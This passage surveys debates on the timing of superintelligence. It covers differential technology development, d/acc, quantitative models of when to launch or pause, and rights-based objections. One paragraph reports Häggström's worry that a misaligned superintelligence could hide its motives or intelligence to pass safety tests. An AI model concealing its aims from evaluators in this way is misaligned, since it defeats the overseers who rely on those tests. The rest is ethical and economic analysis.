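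Ord points out that if advancing all technologies is harmful but advancing protective ones is good, advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything. For example, if advancing everything is worth −1 and the protective technologies contribute +2, the rest contribute −3. Someone who wants all progress to go faster and cites vaccines in its defense may therefore be giving a reason to slow other research.

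The basic idea is old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. In a modern example, governments have hastened solar and wind power to replace fuels that damage the climate.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other dangers. Sandbrink and colleagues observe that efforts to make innovation responsible have mostly considered one technology at a time, and that some technologies replace others or reduce their risks, as when a vaccine protects people from an engineered virus. People can use these relationships only if they recognise them early enough and can change when technologies arrive. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, and that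 the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. It suggests that governments and philanthropists use the approach to decide which research to fund, and considers it especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, a few years of differential development could be quite valuable. This is a much more modest aim than permanent prohibition of a technology, which the mathematician John von Neumann thought contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age.

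### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader programme based on defensive technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The name is a reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism. Buterin shares much of its supporters' enthusiasm, but he wants people to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge disputed claims without a central authority.

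Buterin has a political reason for favouring defence. People who can easily defend themselves, as in the mountains of Switzerland, can be safe and still govern themselves. If attack is easy, they may be frightened into accepting a powerful ruler who promises to protect them. He worries about AI destroying humanity, but also about one company or government using that danger to justify controlling everyone else. Defensive technology could reduce both risks, whereas a central authority over AI might not.

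The plan's weakness is that superintelligence may arrive before the defences do. In a January 2025 update, Buterin accepted that if superintelligence is only a few years away, hastening good technologies may not be enough and people may also have to slow dangerous ones. He suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If stronger measures proved necessary, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI machines would contain chips that stopped them unless several international bodies renewed permission every week.

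This is a substantial concession from someone who began by looking for an alternative to a pause. It is also sensible, because a defence that needs ten more years of work is little use against a danger two years away. But the bodies that controlled the chips would have the kind of central power that d/acc was supposed to avoid, even if they couldn't stop some people's machines without stopping everyone's.

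### Whether safe and dangerous work can be separated

Differential development works only if people can tell protective research from dangerous research and advance one without the other. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen gives the example of researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Physicists studying the atom in the early 20th century could hardly have sorted their work into safe and dangerous parts either.

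AI safety research has the same problem. Work that makes an AI more obedient could prevent it from taking over, but Nielsen points out that an obedient superintelligence could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do terrible harm. He thinks the power AI gives its user matters more than whether the AI or a person is in control. A technique that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful, so companies can sell more of it and build the next system sooner. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with a rogue AI but also create new opportunities for misuse.

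The distinction is still useful, although these examples show that a label such as "safety research" is not enough to classify a project. Better ventilation does very little to help someone design a virus. A method for detecting deception in an AI probably does more for safety than a larger model does, even if it also makes the AI easier to sell. People can compare how much each project advances protection with how much it advances the danger, and fund those with the best balance. They will sometimes be wrong, with the largest errors in basic research, where nobody knows what the results will make possible.

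Nielsen thinks the order of inventions can matter a lot. For example, whether a missile is a threat depends partly on whether the other side already has an effective shield. He favours "coceleration", his term for advancing both safety and capabilities quickly. He counts institutions and defences throughout society as part of safety, along with the design of the AI. Companies will supply some of this safety because customers want reliable products, but he expects markets to neglect or even resist other parts.

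Nielsen calls a simple, cheap method by which a small group could cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". Some of these recipes might work whatever protective technology existed, and he thinks superintelligence is likely to hasten their discovery. Self-replicating machines that consumed living things might be one example. If no defence is possible, people can't develop one first and would have to prevent or postpone the research that leads to the recipe. For superintelligence itself, they would have to decide how long a postponement could last before its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

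## How long to wait for a safer transition

Postponing superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to every other danger for longer. If safety work eventually brings smaller and smaller gains, there will be a date after which waiting does more harm than good. Estimates of that date range from now to several decades away, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about whose survival counts and how large a gamble people should accept for a much longer life.

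### The basic timing rule

The simplest model is Binder's, from 2021, which Bostrom describes as trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything else, and let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a launch at time *t* ends in catastrophe. If a successful launch also removes the background hazard, the chance of getting safely through is

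*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. A little more waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate *h*. It raises the second at the rate −*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)), where −*p*′(*t*) is how fast the launch risk is falling. The product peaks when the two rates are equal:

−*p*′(*t*) = *h* × (1 − *p*(*t*))

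Suppose that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of a tenth of itself per year, so that −*p*′ is 0.1 × *p*. The rule then says to launch once the risk has dropped to

*p* = *h* / (*h* + 0.1)

If the background hazard is 0.2% a year, people should wait to launch until the transition's risk has fallen to about 2%, which takes about 23 years. If the hazard is 2.5% a year, they should launch at once, because the threshold is then 20% and the risk is already at that level.

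| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of getting through, hazard 0.2% | Chance of getting through, hazard 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | **80.0%** |
| 10 | 7.4% | 90.8% | 72.1% |
| 23 | 2.0% | **93.6%** | 55.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The lower hazard is roughly what someone might assume for human extinction from other causes. The higher is roughly the yearly chance of death for a person with 40 years left to live, so the last column gives the chance that such a person both reaches the launch and survives it. Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree by 23 years about how long to wait, because one wants humanity to survive and the other wants the people now alive to survive.

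Binder noticed that this makes self-interested actors dangerous. A government that fears being destroyed in a nuclear war might put its own hazard at 1% a year, and would then launch the transition once the risk fell to about 9%. If researchers publish a safety technique that cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government has reason to go ahead, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 2%. The technique could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even though it makes any given launch safer.

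*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which each developer compares the prize with its own costs and ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Rivals therefore deploy their systems even when the prize is too small to justify the risk. The timing rule describes what a single sensible decision-maker would do, but such a decision-maker may not exist.

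Besides ignoring rivals, the rule treats all successful launches as equally good and all failures as equally bad, so it cannot account for s-risks or a mediocre future. It gives no value to the years before the launch. It also compares each date only with the dates just before and after it, so it could recommend launching a year before an expected breakthrough in safety. If the background hazard never falls towards zero, the rule always recommends launching eventually, however dangerous the machine, because waiting forever would be fatal. That conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can reduce the hazard.

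The best length of wait also depends on how quickly safety work reduces the launch risk, which nobody knows. In the example with the 0.2% hazard, the best wait is 23 years if the launch risk falls at 10% a year, 33 years if it falls at 5%, and 18 years if it falls at 1%. Slower progress lengthens the wait up to a point, because it takes longer to reach a tolerable risk, but very slow progress shortens it, because waiting achieves so little.

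### Growth against extinction

Binder's model doesn't include what people would gain from AI apart from safety. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his first model, an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. They should keep using it as long as

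growth rate / yearly risk > value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, which gives a value of about 6. Since 10% divided by 1% is 10, people should start using the AI. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

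How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People would then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at the price of a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is

7 − 1/*c*

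where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. People would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had run a 4% risk of extinction.

The answer is just as sensitive to the danger. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is less than 6, and people should not use the AI at all. But if γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept the 2% risk that the average American should refuse.

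Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. It also allows for a singularity in the strict sense, with infinite consumption straight away, and for medical advances that halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
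| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. Infinite consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if wellbeing would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1% under the discounting and death rates Jones assumes.

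Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. Death from disease and death in an extinction are the same sort of loss, so preventing one can offset the risk of the other, whereas additional wealth is worth less the more people already have. Caring more about the future then has opposite effects depending on whether AI extends life. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double.

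The 91% figure should not persuade many people, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, and longer lives mean that more people are alive at once. In his simplest example, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that. Someone could want longer lives for people alive today without agreeing that a bigger population makes up for that risk.

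Jones also doesn't ask how long to wait. He acknowledges that safety work might lower the risk, and that it could be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. An error in the original code could make it miss the best answer, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses longer than zero were optimal after all.

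### Superintelligence as surgery

In Bostrom's models, the main benefit of superintelligence is longer life, which also raised Jones's acceptable risks the most. Bostrom compares the decision to develop it to a decision about heart surgery. Without treatment, the patient faces a small daily risk that adds up to certain death, while an operation concentrates the risk into an afternoon. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much better life would be afterwards, how the patient feels about risk, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

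His comparison between launching at once and never launching, which gave the 97% figure, is a special case of a more general formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

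*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 and quality of life stayed the same, the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

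Bostrom then lets people wait. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is nearly Binder's rule, with the individual death rate in place of the risk to humanity. The difference is the small *m*₁, which appears because people still die occasionally after a successful launch and the years before the launch have some value too. The formula gives these waiting times:

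| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

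Long waits make sense only if the danger is great and safety work progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait brings most of the safety benefit, and if it is very slow, many of the people waiting would die before the risk had fallen much.

A large risk remains even after these waits. If the risk falls 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%, whether the risk began at 20% or 95%. If it starts at 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises average remaining life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the additional deaths before launch would outweigh that benefit.

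### Impatience, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then varies his assumptions about people's preferences. Some people value a year of life less the further away it is. Many would enjoy life more after a successful launch, and most would turn down a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. The next table shows what his formulas give under each assumption when the launch risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year.

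| What people care about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same discounting, and life ten times as good after launch | 4.1 years | 32% |
| The same discounting, life twice as good, and some aversion to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

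Discounting lengthens the wait when only years of life matter, because most of the extra 1,360 years are far away and count for little, while an early death takes away years that count almost in full. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want that life to begin soon.

A better life after the launch can shorten the wait, but even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example should still wait 3.6 years. They would have to survive the launch to enjoy it, and until then the launch would be getting safer fast enough to outweigh their risk of dying while they waited.

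To allow for caution, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics and assumes that a longer life has diminishing value. On his middle estimate, a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much, which is enough to make people refuse the coin toss. Using this estimate adds less than two years to the wait in the table.

### People who cannot wait

These averages cover people whose interests conflict. In the example with no discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is still 48%, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years, until it is 11%. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom expects an earlier launch to benefit them more than it would comfortable people.

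He argues that giving priority to the worse off therefore favours haste. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years ahead of them on average than people in rich countries, who live much longer.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If it is those with few years left, priority goes to the old, who need an early launch. If everyone deserves about 70 good years and further years add little, priority goes to the young, who have not had theirs and could lose them in a failed launch. Bostrom accepts that this "full cup" view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects the view. He thinks people undervalue extra years in old age because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of the patients over 80 in one hospital study would give up at most a month of a remaining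 year for excellent health.

He is probably right that a healthy 90-year-old has as much reason to go on living as anyone else. It is less clear that a chance of living to 1,400 should count as much as a child's chance of reaching 70. Someone who thinks it shouldn't can reject the strict version of the full cup view and still want a considerably later launch than is optimal in Bostrom's main models.

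### A fast approach and a short pause

The discussion so far has assumed that the launch risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will fall fastest just after developers build a system that is ready to become a superintelligence, before they deploy it. Until they have built it, researchers have to guess how the system will work. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. Progress will slow down after they have solved the easier problems.

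He divides this period into stages. In some of his scenarios the risk falls at 70% a year during an initial burst lasting weeks or months, at 25% a year for perhaps another year, at 5% a year for several years, and at 2% a year after that. Suppose that the burst lasts four months and that the risk is 50% at the start. It drops to about 33% by the end of the burst and to 25% a year later. In the basic model, once the risk is falling at only 5% a year, waiting longer makes sense only if the risk is above 32%, so people should launch after 16 months. If the risk had started at 80%, it would still be 40% at that point, and they should wait another four and a half years.

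The same reasoning can favour developing the system faster. An extra year of safety work before the system exists might cut the final launch risk from 25% to about 24%. That raises the chance of surviving the launch from 75% to about 76%, a relative gain of less than 2%, while about 2.5% of people die during the year. So in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry towards the capable system and wait later, when waiting reduces the risk more.

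The length of the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, which would be a reason to cut the pause short. A breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to extend it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might do well to wait 50 years, since this would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

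In the most elaborate model, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, for an average of 50%. They test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. If they could run one test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most scenarios this leads to a short delay on average, and people do better than if they fixed the launch date in advance.

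The tests in this model are crude, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail them. That may not be true of real tests. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might realise what was happening and hide its motives or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of good results could lead people to launch at the worst time.

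### Slowing down early or pausing late

Bostrom's preference for a late pause also relies on the assumption that AI is dangerous only at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models AI as dangerous throughout a period of development that begins when it can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways to slow AI companies down.

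Gan divides the danger into state risk, which grows with every month that a model exists, and transition risk, which comes with each step to a stronger model. Going more slowly increases state risk and does not by itself change transition risk, so it makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. During a complete halt there is no transition risk, but existing models can still do harm.

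A month's pause is therefore worth having if

(safety gained in the month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of standing still for the month)

A pause does more good and carries less risk early than late. At the beginning, nearly all the danger is still ahead and the existing model is fairly harmless. Near the end, little danger remains to reduce, and the existing model is so dangerous that a pause would mostly prolong people's exposure to it. At the usual level of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile after about the sixteenth of the 18 months.

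Gan then considers a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power from building stronger models to safety research. Pausing at the very beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. If half of what researchers learn from the early models stops being useful by the end, the best time to start is only two months later. A much later pause, starting in the tenth month, is best only if both of these conditions hold, and even then the later start reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

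These results weaken the case for leaving the pause until last, but they don't contradict Bostrom as much as they seem to. Gan's model starts with an AI that can already do all the work of software engineers, so an early pause in this model might come fairly late in Bostrom's approach. The model also leaves out deaths from ordinary causes during the wait and assumes no danger after the period ends. A late pause could still be better if Bostrom is right that researchers learn much more from the last system than from its predecessors, and if that system is safe enough to study. The disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from weaker systems and how dangerous it is merely to possess a stronger one.

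### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers only people who now exist and leaves future generations to later work. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. His models assume that someone could choose the date of the transition, although nobody has that much control and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

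Häggström, a mathematical statistician who has long written about AI risk, calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and then, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks that when humanity is in such danger, a philosopher is responsible for which view he chooses to work out first. Because Bostrom states the surgery comparison without qualification, other critics expected people to quote it and forget the assumptions.

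Bostrom replied to similar complaints online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often make progress by studying one part at a time. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective, including *Astronomical Waste*. He accepted that people might well quote him misleadingly. His reply defends the models well as philosophy, but is weaker as a defence of the surgery comparison, because whether superintelligence is like an operation or like Russian roulette depends on the moral view he declined to endorse.

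### Whether anyone would take the gamble

Häggström doubts that people want what the models assume. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the answer to be disbelief rather than 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of the models could say that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls imposing the gamble on them for that reason paternalism.

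Bostrom's allowance for caution doesn't go far enough to meet this objection. On his middle estimate, and without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth about 14 times as much as 40, so people should accept up to a 93% chance of death to get them. Suppose that they would accept at most 10%, and that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year. Bostrom's formula for lives of different value then gives a wait of about 31 years instead of 9.4, by which time the risk is about 2%. A person-affecting view is therefore compatible with a long delay. Bostrom's waits are so short because he assumes that people would accept a very high risk of death for a chance at a very long life.

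A further objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The 97% result would then apply equally to a machine certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would think it right to build that machine. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a machine with a 97% chance of killing everybody, because the survivors could have descendants. So if it would be monstrous to build the machine that spares 3%, it is hard to see how building the other could be acceptable.

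Bostrom answered that the first model was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models account for some of what it leaves out. He also thought that deliberately killing a random part of the population could be worse than allowing technology to continue, even if the expected number of deaths was the same. Some egalitarians would also object that the version in which the deaths are certain leaves a few people with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing. These differences are real, but they don't resolve the point about descendants. Jones makes the same simplification, treating a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and concedes that many people would want to be more careful about extinction.

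### Children, future generations and other wishes

Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom considers the first wish and thinks it makes little difference overall, because old people may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may accept an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

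That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover people who want to have children later or who would be horrified to belong to the last generation. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their existing citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. One critic accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out as long as everyone now alive is happy to the end. Most politicians would surely regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe.

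People who think the future of humanity is worth a modest sacrifice should favour a much longer wait than Bostrom's basic model recommends. Suppose, as one commenter on the paper suggested, that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 50% risk falling 10% a year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the chance that the launch kills everyone would drop from 19% to about 6%. At a background hazard of 0.2% a year, the extra ten years would add only about a 2% risk of some other catastrophe.

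Critics also complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of saving the same lives, such as slowing ageing with medicine or preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them. He said that progress on either would justify a later launch, but he thought that few people would choose preservation and that research on ageing had moved slowly. If narrower AI systems could speed up that research, people would have another reason to pause once they had those systems, because fewer people would die during the wait.

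Some people's wishes are harder to include in a model. Religious people and many others see no need to live for centuries, and they might dislike the world that superintelligence created even if they were healthy in it. A model can give their extra years a lower value, but it still averages them with everyone else's and produces one launch date for the whole world. Bostrom compares the launch to surgery, but a surgeon has a single patient, who can refuse the operation. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

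## Consent, rights and precaution as other standards

Suppose a patient will probably die of heart disease within a year, and an operation would double her chance of surviving. If she understands this and refuses, the surgeon may not sedate her and operate anyway, however good the operation is in expectation. Bostrom's comparison assumes a patient who chooses surgery. Anyone who launched a superintelligence would be making that choice for eight billion people, including some who would refuse and many more whom nobody had asked. If this is like operating on an unwilling patient, a launch with a high expected valence could still be wrong.

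### The argument from rights

The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right that others not kill them.
2. They also have a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent.
3. Launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
4. Most people have not consented.
5. Nobody may violate a person's rights just because the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.
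6. So nobody may launch a superintelligence yet, even if its expected valence is positive.

The conclusion includes the word "yet" because either consent or enough safety work would remove the objection. The conclusion holds even if the launch goes well. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if the gun doesn't fire. Some philosophers think this is because the risk itself damages the stranger's interests or autonomy.

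Doctors operate on unconscious patients without consent because they presume the patients would agree. A developer could try the same defence for babies, but it is much weaker for adults, who can be asked.

The most troublesome step is from a right against being killed to a right against being put at risk of death. If people have a right against every risk of death they haven't accepted, then even making toast is forbidden, because it carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), calls this the "Paralysis Problem" and considers two solutions. Rights theorists could set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or they could let people infringe the right as long as they owe compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right probably can't be defended without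 an adequate account of the threshold.

Compensation is useless in this case, because extinction leaves nobody to pay or receive it. A risk threshold is more promising, even if it is vague. Nobody can say exactly how dangerous a toaster must be before using it wrongs the neighbours, but a one in ten chance of burning down the street is clearly too high. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% can therefore use the argument without knowing the exact threshold, but someone who puts it at 0.4%, as the typical superforecaster did, needs to know whether the threshold is lower than that.

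*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) bases an ethics of risk on the rights of those who impose risks as well as those exposed to them. This helps explain why driving is acceptable, since drivers expose one another to similar risks and would all lose a great deal if nobody could drive. A few companies building a superintelligence would expose billions of people who impose no comparable risk on the companies, although those people might share in the benefits.

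A philosopher at Stockholm University argues that the strength of a person's right against risk should vary with their attitude to risk, since that attitude is evidence of how much they value what the right protects. On this view, someone who longs for a chance to live 1,400 years has a weaker claim against an early launch than someone who dreads the risk. That seems right when people can be treated separately, as two patients can, but a launch would expose both people to the same risk at the same time.

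### The deaths that delay would cause

Consequentialists reply that people also die because of delay. When a critic asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, Barnett answered that he did not find the distinction between causing harm and allowing it very compelling. If he is right, a death from a disease that AI would have cured counts the same as a death caused by AI, and the argument from rights reduces to a calculation of expected valence.

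Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, describes the common view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. In Barnett's example, a ten-year pause saves 1% of the population from AI but loses up to 8.3% to other causes. To justify the pause, causing a death must be more than about eight times as bad as allowing one. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of the other deaths, a factor of about two is enough. Many people would accept a factor of two, and some would accept eight.

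The distinction also faces a paralysis problem. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that nearly everything people do leads to someone's death through long chains of consequences, so a strict rule against doing harm seems to require people to do as little as possible. A rights theorist can reply that an unforeseeable death three centuries after a car journey is very different from a danger the developers themselves have described.

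A ban may also do more than allow deaths. A bystander who doesn't rescue a drowning man lets him die, but a bystander who holds back the lifeguard does something worse. A government that stops a company from releasing a cure looks more like the second bystander. Still, it would be right to hold back a lifeguard who was about to drive through a crowded beach to reach the water. The comparison therefore supports a ban only while the launch is dangerous, and it doesn't justify blocking safer AI systems that could save some of the same people.

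Delay doesn't have everyone's consent either. A woman with months to live may want the launch today, and nobody has asked her whether she agrees to wait. Defenders of rights will say that her consent is needed only to endanger her, not to leave her as she is. But if one refusal is enough to forbid the launch, the most cautious person on Earth can block it for everyone.

### Complaints from the living and the unborn

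Contractualism seems a natural theory for someone who objects to sacrificing individuals for a better total outcome. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together, so a hundred headaches never outweigh one death.

Contractualism can favour an immediate launch even when waiting would save more lives. Suppose waiting a year would cut the chance that the launch kills everyone from 20% to 15%, and a successful launch would cure every disease. Someone who will otherwise die this year would lose an 80% chance of survival by waiting. For everyone else, launching now raises the risk of death by five percentage points. The dying person has by far the strongest complaint, so contractualism favours launching now. Adding up the lives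 favours waiting, which saves about 400 million people in expectation and loses about 50 million. Contractualism is designed to protect individuals from the majority, but here it exposes the majority to extra danger for the sake of the dying. To avoid this, a contractualist would have to say that people can't demand a rescue that endangers everyone else, which reintroduces the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

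*Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, applies contractualism to the far future. In one of her cases, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would remove. The money for the pills could instead almost certainly save Arthur, who already has the disease. The pills would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but each person at risk has a tiny complaint compared with Arthur's.

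One way to resist this is to count complaints "ex post", by how many people will actually suffer, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pills, and their complaints are as strong as Arthur's. But Curran points out that the risks in a catastrophe aren't independent. A rogue AI kills everyone or no one, so no likely future contains 5,000 victims. Instead, there are 100 million complaints of death, each discounted to 0.005% of its full strength. She argues that most efforts to protect the far future therefore generate very weak claims, and in *Longtermism and aggregation* she extends the argument to other theories that limit how far people may add claims together.

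Curran discusses an uncomfortable consequence of her argument. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million, and a government can either protect the city or save one sick man. Contractualism seems to favour saving the man. Curran replies that a government protecting many places against many disasters can be confident of saving somebody eventually, so it can justify the whole programme. This reply is little help with a Singularity, because that will probably happen only once.

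These claims are weak mostly because one person can do so little. If a donation would lower the risk from AI by one in a million, each future person's complaint against a donor who withholds it rests on a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting. If a worldwide delay would lower the risk by five percentage points, each would have a much stronger complaint against a failure to delay. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for prioritising the far future is more robust for institutions than for individuals, and the timing of a Singularity is a good example. Curran also assumes that future people can have complaints at all, though a delay would change which people are born.

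Charlotte Unruh questions whether anyone has a duty to bring about the best future. Her chapter in the same book, "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", responds to Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They hold that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so would violate no serious rights. Unruh replies that people must help others often enough, but they may choose whom to help and how, and need not pick the best option even when it requires little sacrifice.

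*In defense of stakes sensitivity* objects to this with the case of a person whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot to save a drowning stranger. Surely they can't refuse to press it on the grounds that their own cause is music. The example is convincing for rescues that have no downside, but less so as an argument for hastening a Singularity, which would always have some. Even the principle Unruh rejects applies only when no serious rights are at stake, so it can't justify imposing a deadly risk on people who object. According to the essay *Longtermism*, she also points out that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit. If so, the people a launch might kill are a stronger reason to wait than the trillions of happy people who would otherwise never exist are to hurry.

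### Who may decide

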